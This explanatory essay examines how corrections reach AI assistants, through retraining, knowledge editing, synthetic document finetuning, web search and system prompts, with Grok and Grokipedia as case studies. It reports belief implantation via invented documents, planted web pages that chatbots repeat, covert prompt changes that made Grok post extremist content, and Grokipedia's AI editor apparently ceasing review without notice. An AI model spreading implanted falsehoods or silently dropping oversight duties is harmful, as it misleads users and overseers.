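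An operator might also make its model look more accurate in the log than it is by correcting only the answers to the exact questions listed there. The model would then give 1897 when someone asked when the bridge opened, but might still say that the bridge was 71 years old in 1950, which would be its age if it had opened in 1879. Outside testers would have to ask their own questions to detect such errors.

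## How corrections reach a model's training data and weights

If an operator accepts the historian's evidence about the iron bridge, it still has to get the date 1897 into the model. It can wait for the town to correct its website, then collect the corrected page and train the next model on it. Or it can change the weights of the model people are using now, which is faster but can make other answers worse.

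### From a corrected page to a new model

Operators replace their models in a cycle. They collect text from the web and other sources, filter it, and train a new model on it. The model learns most of its facts at this stage, and further training then adjusts how it behaves. Operators then test the model, release it, and eventually retire it.

A correction published between a model's training cutoff and its release is too late to be in that model's training data. The table shows how long this period lasted for six recent models.

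| Model | Training cutoff | Released | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | January 2025 | November 2025 | About 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | About 3 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | About 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | About 5 months |
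| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | About 4 months |

Most of these dates come from the operators' documentation, such as Google's *Gemini models*, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra's launch date comes from a third-party directory, *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026).

People may go on using a model for a year or more after its release. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.5 will retire on 22 January 2027. If the town corrected its website at the start of September 2025, just after that model's training data ended, the model could keep giving 1879 for almost 17 months. The gap was longer for Claude Opus 3. Its training data ended in August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and it retired on 5 January 2026, about 28 months later. These retirement dates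 apply to the versions that other companies build into their products, but people who use Anthropic's own app may get a newer model sooner.

Google sometimes replaces models much faster. It made Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 2 September 2026. Five weeks later it deprecated the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and began automatically sending requests for it to the new one.

A newer model doesn't always have newer facts, though. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) warns that the model's knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, despite the official cutoff of March 2026. An error corrected in February 2025 could therefore still appear in a model released 19 months later.

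### Why the cutoff date can mislead

A model has probably seen little about the last few months before its training cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for months or years after it happens. Anthropic, for example, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a training cutoff of August 2025 but a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025.

A model's real cutoff can be more than three months earlier than its declared one. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates the real cutoff from a model's answers to time-sensitive questions. It put the cutoff of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at September 2023, ten months before the date OpenAI had declared. The model refused about 6% of questions about earlier events and only 32% of questions about later ones, so it usually tried to answer even when asked about later events.

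Old copies are part of the problem because training data can contain several versions of the same document, some of which contradict each other, as *Dated Data* (2024) points out. The paper measures a model's perplexity, which is roughly how poorly it predicts a text, on dated versions of the same document. The weights best fit the version with the lowest perplexity, which may date from well before the official cutoff. In the paper's example, someone asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that what it has learned about the tax code dates from 2022.

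### New facts that a model has learned but doesn't use

A correction can also get into the weights but make little difference to the model's answers. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *ViAdminShift*, using a reform that changed thousands of facts on one day. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. Official tables list what became of each one, so there is little doubt about the right answers.

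Of the 67 models Phan and Nguyen tested, at least 20 had learned about the reform. These models could name the new province for at least half of the old addresses when the question mentioned the reform. But when the question simply asked which province an old address was in, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a month and year from after the reform raised some models to 100%. The weights evidently held both the old and new provinces, and the models gave the old ones by default. Phan and Nguyen suggest that this may be because there is so much text from before the reform.

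Because a question naming an abolished district might be about the old map, the researchers also asked about wards by their current names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in at least 85% of their answers, which suggests that they had interpreted the first question literally. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Some answers were more useful than the strict score implies, since Fable 5.1 often gave the old province and then added that it had changed.

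Models did worse on the details. Several got the new province right for 68 to 84% of the wards that had changed province, but got the new name right for at most 4% of renamed wards. A small bridge is more like a ward than a province, because few people write about it and even fewer write about a correction to its opening date.

### Official corrections that never reached the data

In many of these cases, we can't tell whether a correction was missing from the training data or present but outweighed. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) looked directly at four public datasets. The study uses official corrections, so there is usually no dispute about which version applies.

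When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a correction called a corrigendum. The original stays online unchanged, and a separate consolidated version includes the correction. EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, contains the laws as first published. Gracia found 2,082 corrections for which a search could distinguish the wrong wording from the right one. The dataset still had the wrong wording in 1,989 of them, or 95.5%. A check of 337,204 documents in the dataset found no corrigenda. The first search rule failed its accuracy check, with 24 of 30 results correct. The 95.5% figure depends on a revised rule, which got all 30 right.

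Many of these mistakes are trivial. Each correction concerns a single language version (French, Italian or English). In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and without it only 20 remain. One serious mistake was in the French version of a directive on road transport workers' working time, which required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

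The errors had also spread. At least 124 of them appeared in FineWeb-2, a huge collection of web text, and 113 of those were on websites outside the EU's institutions. The EU can issue corrigenda, but it can't edit those sites. Gracia also searched a sample of FineWeb, a related collection, for mistakes in the technical standards that computers follow on the internet. At least 60 of 2,321 officially verified errors still appeared in pages collected more than a month after someone had reported them, and a later page had the corrected text for only two of the 60. The finding is fragile, because a stricter rule about dates reduces the 60 errors to two.

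The scientific corpus peS2o contained about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those Gracia searched for. In a sample of 145, 79% had no notice of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. Wikipedia's editors can take years to deal with a retracted paper, but they can put a warning next to the sentence that relies on it. A retracted paper isn't always wrong. Only 27% of the retraction notices mentioned errors or unreliable results, while others gave reasons such as plagiarism or publishing the same paper twice.

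### What models answered about the corrected passages

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors, without giving them any documents. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and three from the French company Mistral. Of the 295 answers, 57% gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 (45%) gave the wrong one. Because there were so few questions, the true figure could be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Only one answer stated that the model didn't know.

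The 45% rate suggests that the models couldn't identify which version applied, not that they favored the errors, since random guessing would give 50%. A second test supports this. When Gracia showed the models both versions together and asked which was correct, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second.

When each version had its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, those four models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose correctly only 65% of the time. The test was easy because the question said that one version came from a corrigendum, but it shows that the larger models could use the information once they had it. Gracia proposes that dataset builders add a field to each document pointing to any correction or retraction. The EU's website and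 Crossref, a registry of scientific papers, already publish such links. No one has tested whether labels would work as well in training data as they did in a question.

The study has other limits. A single AI model, Claude, did all the readings and judgements, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked the examples. The five models were not the strongest available in October 2026, and they couldn't search the web, as many assistants can. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study.

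The most important limit is that nobody has shown the errors in these datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia tested this by comparing a legal model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. The legal model favoured the wrong wording in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, so the legal data had not made it worse. The operators of the big assistants mostly don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the same errors.

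Even so, a careful reader could easily miss the mistake the study describes. Someone who doubts an assistant's answer and looks up the original law will find the same error in an official document.

### Changing one fact in the weights

An operator that doesn't want to wait for the next model can try knowledge editing, which changes the weights directly so that the model gives a new answer on a particular fact. The best-known early methods are ROME, from 2022, and MEMIT, from 2023, which can edit many facts at once. Both are now mainly of historical interest.

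The first step is to find where the model stores the fact. Researchers give it the start of a sentence, such as "The iron bridge opened in", and scramble the numbers that represent the bridge so that the model no longer gives the right year. They then restore the original numbers at one point in the network at a time to see where doing so brings back the right answer. With ROME, the points that mattered most were mostly in the middle layers, as the model processed the last word of the subject's name.

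The next step is to work out a small change to the weights there. The layer takes a list of numbers, *k*, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, *W*, to produce an output, *Wk*. Suppose *k* is the list that arrives when the model reads the bridge's name. A search procedure finds a different output, *v*, that would lead the model to write 1897. ROME then replaces *W* with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*) × *u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

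Here *u* is another list of numbers, and *u*ᵀ is the same list written as a row. Multiplying *u*ᵀ by *k* gives a single number. ROME calculates *u* so that the change alters the layer's outputs for ordinary text as little as possible.

For the bridge, the new output is exactly *v*. For any other input *m*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*m*/*u*ᵀ*k*. That fraction is close to zero if the input has little in common with the bridge. If it is 0.3 for the aqueduct next door, the aqueduct's output shifts by 0.3 times (*v* − *Wk*), and the date the model gives for it may change too.

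The last step is to test the result. The model should give 1897 when someone words the question differently, and it should still name the right engineer. It should also update facts that depend on the date, so that the bridge's age in 1950 changes from 71 to 53. RippleEdits, a widely used set of tests, checks related facts in six ways, including whether the edit carries over to other names for the same thing. Scores on it can overstate how well a method works. For example, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calculates them only for edits that succeeded in changing the fact itself.

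### Why early results looked better than they were

Papers on knowledge editing used to report that about 96% of edits worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on ordinary questions that a model had answered wrongly and found an average success rate of 38.5%.

Most of the difference came from how the earlier papers scored answers. At each step, their tests gave the model the correct preceding words, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest of the answer. They also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the correct one. Without that help, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day by writing that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

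Facts that should change together are even harder to correct. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that change the weights passed fewer than half of the RippleEdits tests, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit can also change facts that should stay the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes unwanted changes both to other facts about the same thing and to facts that seem unrelated but have similar representations inside the model. After a correction about a bridge, a tester can guess that the name of its engineer needs checking, but has no obvious reason to check a fact about a Belgian cyclist.

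These problems may help explain why OpenAI, by noyb's account, told Max Schrems that it couldn't correct his birth date, even though ROME was about two years old by then. OpenAI could probably have used the methods of the time to change the answer to one wording of the question, but it would have been much harder to promise that ChatGPT would always give the right date without causing damage elsewhere.

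### Thousands of edits in a row

A default source would need far more than one correction. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. The average success rate fell to about 10%, and the average score on unrelated questions to about 21%. Later edits damaged earlier ones. When the researchers added 100 edits in five batches, the first batch worked well initially but got sharply worse as they added the others.

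The methods have improved since then. In January 2026, *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) still described the decline over long sequences of edits as largely unresolved. In February, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reported that four earlier methods had reduced a model's general language abilities to almost nothing, typically within 4,000 edits, while its own method kept most of those abilities stable through 20,877. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of answers that were still good after 20,000 edits. In May, *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reported good results after 2 million.

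For comparison, Wikipedia receives 2 million edits in about four days. Many of those edits aren't corrections, and no model would need all of them. The capacity of these methods is no longer tiny compared with the number of corrections a model would need.

These results call for caution because most of the papers tested their own methods, usually on open models with seven or eight billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading assistants. A method that handles thousands of edits on scattered subjects also may not handle many edits about the same one, and a historian with a whole archive on the bridge might make 20 corrections in an afternoon. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested many edits about one subject on two models. On one of them, its method's overall score dropped from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

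A different approach is to build models that are easier to edit. *EngramEdit* (2026) works with a model that uses short sequences of words to look up entries in a separate memory. After 5,000 edits made by changing selected entries, the model kept more than 96% of its original average score on general tasks. These entries are a little like encyclopedia entries that an editor can open. This approach only helps if operators design their models with such a memory.

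### Teaching a model with invented documents

Another way to change what a model has learned is to train it a little more on text that contains the new fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a version called synthetic document finetuning. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a claim was true. An AI model used this description to produce tens of thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then criticised and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in every conversation.

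All 24 claims they implanted this way were false. For instance, they taught the model that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. They then tested whether the false temperature affected the model's work by giving it tasks such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second AI model argue with it over four turns.

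The model generally used the false facts in its work and often defended them in the argument, citing details from the invented documents. Direct editing with a method called AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. A persuasive prompt could make the model use a false fact, but the model often dropped it under pressure. Document training fell short mainly on claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity. The model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it.

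This is encouraging for the iron bridge. A wrong year is the kind of plausible detail that the method handled well, so 40,000 documents with the right year should be able to replace it. The model would probably also be less likely to accept 1879 when a user insisted on it. But if the operator had accepted a bad correction, the model would be just as unlikely to accept the historian's date, even if she cited her programme from the opening ceremony.

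The method also requires a lot of text. Repairing 1,000 facts at this rate would take 40 million documents, and the researchers mostly implanted one fact at a time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how 1,000 would interact. Perhaps a few hundred documents would be enough for an obscure date that the model had barely learned.

### What a repair in the weights costs

A repair to the weights of a default source would reach every user as soon as the operator released it, which no publisher of a printed encyclopedia could manage, but so would any side effects. Suppose an assistant gives a billion answers a day, ten of them about the bridge, and an edit that fixes those ten spoils one in a million of the others. The edit then breaks about a thousand answers a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator might reasonably refuse to edit the weights just to correct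 answers about one bridge. It would do better to apply many corrections together and run a large set of tests before release, although this would delay the bridge correction until the next batch.

People outside the company might not know what had changed. Weights have no equivalent of Wikipedia's edit history. Comparing two sets of weights shows only that many numbers differ, and the public can't see the weights of most leading assistants anyway. Phan and Nguyen warn that a company can change a model without changing its name, so they treat the answers they saved as the only reliable record of what they tested.

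This matters more because the same methods can teach a model false facts. An operator, or a government putting pressure on one, could train a model to give a false account of a massacre with the technique that would correct the error about the bridge. Inspecting the model might not reveal this, because Slocum and colleagues found that plausible false facts often looked much like genuine knowledge inside the model, and only those that contradicted basic world knowledge stood out clearly. Outsiders would have to detect the false account by comparing the model's answers with another source.

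An operator who needs to correct a single date can avoid most of these costs by leaving the weights alone and having the assistant check the town's website.

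## Corrections through web search and operator instructions

If the town corrects its website on a Monday, an assistant that searches the web could give tourists the right year later that week. The operator could correct the answer even sooner by adding a line to the system prompt.

### How a corrected page reaches an answer

When a tourist asks about the bridge, the assistant may answer from its weights alone or search the web. To search, the model writes one or more queries, such as the town's name followed by "iron bridge opening date". A search engine looks these up in its index, a regularly updated record of web pages, and returns the pages it ranks highest. Software then adds passages from some of those pages to the model's input. The model writes its answer in the usual way, but the passages affect how probable each continuation is.

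Updating the index requires no retraining, as *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) points out, but it isn't instant. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that Google took up to two days to index new pages they published on an established website.

An assistant may cite a page, use its content without a link, link to it without using its content, or leave it out. Even when the assistant links to a page, a reader may not find the claim there. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Few of these claims were fabricated. Google replied that its overviews sometimes combine several pages.

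### When the page contradicts the weights

A model may find the corrected page and still answer 1879 if its weights favour that answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict. The supplied text can contradict the weights, two supplied texts can contradict each other, or the weights can be inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer. A question about the bridge could involve all three.

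Experiments on whether models follow a supplied passage over what they learned in training have had very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. In a 2021 experiment that only swapped one name for another in a passage, models gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment with fluent passages written to contradict the model, they followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Quantity also matters, since models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

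The model should usually accept the right year from a clear web page over the one it remembers, but it may also accept a wrong one. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time on tasks that called for its own knowledge, compared with 33.7% when its input contained plausible conflicting text.

The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is unfortunate, because people most need retrieval for facts that change. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) found that misleading evidence did the most damage where a model had no reliable knowledge of its own. The year a small bridge opened doesn't change, and the model probably learned little about it in training, so an assistant is likely to accept whatever year it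 finds.

### Full Fact's test before and after publication

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing whether its articles changed chatbots' answers. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked several models a neutrally worded question about the claim, and they asked it again after the article appeared. They queried Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 through the operators' developer APIs.

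The results, published in August, cover 39 major errors from the first five months. Most were about pictures and videos. For example, three of the models accepted an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real.

Full Fact gives no total for improved answers, but we can make a rough count from its lists. They have 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards. Five of those six are old errors that persisted, and one is new. Several models often made the same mistake, so the first list contains 60 wrong answers if we count each model separately. Six of those persisted. The other 54 may all have improved, but Full Fact explicitly describes only ten corrections. It doesn't give ChatGPT's later answer, for example, about a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission that ChatGPT had wrongly accepted as real.

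Grok invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After a fact-check appeared, it dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor.

The models often cited Full Fact's articles in their new answers, so at least some of the corrections very probably came from retrieving those articles. We can't tell how many would have happened anyway, because chatbots' answers vary, other outlets may have debunked the same claims, and the test had no comparison group of false claims that nobody had checked.

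The operators objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that the test didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date. It had tested the same claims on the Gemini website and found them "consistently debunked". But Google ran this retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered before they were published.

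### When the search finds the wrong page

Web search can help correct a model's errors only if it finds the correction. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that ordinary web search did little to help models judge claims. The researchers then built a database of summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and gave the models the most relevant ones. Accuracy rose by 233% on average, and the best set-up reached 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, up from 0.27. Finding the right page is much easier in a database of finished fact-checks than on the open web, so searching the web harder is unlikely to bring gains like these.

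An outdated page or a copy of the error can also rank above the correction. For a later study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found that they sometimes presented old information as current. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek relied on an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik to claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets.

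Such failures seem to be the exception for the leading chatbots, at least in English. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The scoring favored the search engines, because a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page could pass even if a reader might click on a false result listed above a true one.

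The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories more than half the time. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had gone wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This removed the false answers but left people who typed those queries to find the truth among the links.

Web access had looked more dangerous a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% the year before. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) linked the rise to the addition of web search and fewer refusals, two changes that had also made the tools more useful. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

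### A planted hot dog champion

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the result as fact, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He tried this after a tip that businesses were using the same trick to promote themselves, and he found examples involving health products and financial advice.

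Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. But his second hoax, about traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping, was still in Google's AI Overview when the Scientific American presenter searched for it during the interview.

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its rules against search spam also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. PPC Land (2026) says the clarification applies existing rules to AI and adds no new ones. Gizmodo reports that Google can rank an offending site lower in its results or remove it. These penalties apply once Google has identified a planted page, but they don't alert people who have already read the false answer.

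Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published a page claiming the hot dog title for herself, but the attempt failed. Germain suspects that his claim ranked higher because the BBC and several blogs had written about it. If he is right, his article exposing the hoax may have helped the false claim persist.

Guerra and colleagues measured how often planted web pages appear in AI answers. They invented 56 topics with little or no web coverage, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, including those that only linked to it. Only 26.8% of the answers that used its content carried a warning. Sceptical wording helped a little at most.

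The pages had to be findable, though. Fifteen were on new sites that the researchers had not submitted to any search engine. The other 41 had a success rate of 42.3%, which is enough to account for almost all of the 31%. The historian would face the same obstacle if she put her evidence on a new blog.

The paper also found that ChatGPT's odds of retrieving a real page were roughly twice as high when the page had accurate technical terms or statistics, and lower when its prose was fluent. Both a town archivist and a hoaxer can write pages with the features that raise the odds.

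Planting many false pages may matter less than choosing a subject that few other sources cover. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), a Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. But Guerra and colleagues cite a study that attributed the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to a lack of other sources, not to the number of articles published. A single false page about an obscure bridge might therefore be enough to mislead an assistant, though one good page might prevent this.

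### One line for every user

Operator instructions don't have to compete with other pages in a search. Changing them can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update, according to Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, in Fortune (2025). OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions in April 2025 to reduce its flattery.

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what else can travel this way. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without authority from Musk, and wrote that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

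A second change followed in May. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked, even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

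Grok's talk of "white genocide" was hard for users to miss, and it lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI reversed the change to Grok's prompt and said someone had circumvented its review process, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company didn't name the person, according to Neowin (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

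### Sixteen hours in July

The next episode began with a deliberate change to Grok's instructions. In June, Grok had stated that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

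By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that far-right users noticed and goaded it further. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, and by the afternoon Grok had stopped posting text replies. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

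xAI's own account, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, gives a different cause. The company blamed an update to code that fed the chatbot, which made Grok echo posts by X users, including extremist ones. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, according to Maginative (2025), and xAI says it was active for 16 hours. Both explanations may be partly right. The new lines had been in place since the weekend, but the timing of the worst posts fits the code update better.

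Instructions were less reliable for correcting Grok's political slant. On 12 July, Musk complained that he had spent several hours trying to fix it through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

Web search then brought part of the problem back. xAI's newer model, Grok 4, had no surname. When people asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier episode, and answered "MechaHitler". In response, xAI changed the prompt again. Willison (2025) identifies the main addition as a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of its earlier versions.

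### Speed without a second editor

A prankster can change a Wikipedia page in seconds, but any reader can change it back. Only the operator can change an assistant's instructions or undo a bad change to them. If the assistant gives a billion answers a day, a bad line left in its instructions for 16 hours will be part of the input for about 670 million answers. A planted web page could not reach as many people, because the assistant would read it only when searching for that page's subject.

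The Grok errors were also unusually easy to notice because Grok's replies were public and many were absurd or vile. An instruction that gave the wrong year for the bridge or played down a massacre would produce plausible answers in private chats.

Review by a second employee would help against a rogue colleague, which is how xAI described the problem in May, but it offers little protection when the owner wants the change, as Musk did in July. The operator could also try each new instruction on 1% of users for a day before giving it to everyone. This would expose far fewer people to a bad instruction, but it would also delay urgent corrections by a day for the other 99%.

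Publishing the instructions doesn't slow repairs down, and it lets outsiders see what changed. The Decoder reports that the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok using xAI's prompts from different dates. Grok didn't answer when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the 16 May prompt, but it made a definite claim under the 6 July one. Readers could trace the new answer to xAI's new wording. The published prompt was less useful for understanding the code update, which xAI didn't explain until its apology, late on the Friday after the posts.

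## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that an AI edits

Grok, an AI model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), writes Grokipedia's articles and decides which corrections to accept. Editors do this work at Britannica, and volunteers do it at Wikipedia. xAI publishes a log of Grok's decisions, which outsiders have used to measure how quickly Grok handles corrections and to discover that it had stopped handling them.

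### What Grok changed in Wikipedia's text

xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk accuses of left-wing bias. But much of the text came from Wikipedia, as Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, reported the next day. Wikipedia's licence allows such copying. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, relays Musk's statement that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

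For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 articles in the site's first days, or 99.8% of the total, and compared their text and citations with Wikipedia's. The total was therefore probably 885,279, as PolitiFact reports, not 855,279. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that over half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia, some word for word. It also reports that Grok heavily rewrote a smaller group, often on sensitive subjects, and added many less reputable sources. In *Elon Musk’s latest move*, Dezső found that the entries may cite the conspiracy site Infowars, and that one stresses the "empirical basis" of the "white genocide" theory, which the Grok chatbot repeatedly brought up in May 2025.

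When PolitiFact reviewed passages that differed from Wikipedia's, it found that the new text lacked references, had references that didn't support it, or contained misleading or opinionated claims. Some of the additions went further than their sources. DiResta's entry tied her team to Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which even the Congressional testimony that had spread false claims about her team hadn't alleged.

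The articles Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia include two decades of corrections and any errors the volunteers had missed, but not later corrections. If a volunteer fixed the year of the iron bridge on Wikipedia in November 2025, a copy made in October would still have the wrong year until Grok changed it.

### How Grok decides on a suggestion

Suppose Grokipedia's entry on the bridge says 1879. The historian can't edit the page, but she can highlight the passage, describe the change she wants and link to her evidence. Grok then reviews her suggestion. The article's public log lists the suggestion as "in review", then as "approved" or "rejected", and finally as "implemented" if Grok approved it. In *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart called the results of an early version of this system messy.

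The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected Grok's decisions on suggested edits from a live feed on the site. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (February 2026) reports that Grok had begun to submit many suggestions of its own, and that their number rose sharply in December. Grok soon made more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. The median decision took roughly three minutes (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

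The three minutes cover only the time Grok took to decide on a suggested change. The error might have been on the page for months before anyone suggested one. Comparing the three minutes with the hours Wikipedia's volunteers took to remove planted errors is also misleading, because most of those hours passed before anyone noticed the errors. A fairer comparison is with a request on a Wikipedia talk page, which may wait days for a reply or never get one. Grok was typically far faster than that, though DiResta waited about two weeks.

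Grok's own suggestions seemed to come from trending topics or the day's news on X. This would keep prominent pages current but do little for old, quiet pages, where errors last longest on Wikipedia. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok suggested adding the refusal to her entry. It then rejected its own suggestion on the grounds that a minor quarrel would "dilute focus on notable events", and a human editor might well have agreed. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although the latest batch, released the day before, mentioned him several times.

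The acceptance rates don't measure how good the decisions were. The log contained genuine corrections, but also spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically. A perfect reviewer might have accepted half of these suggestions, or nine-tenths, and someone would have to check a sample by hand to find out.

### How Charlie Savage got his entry changed

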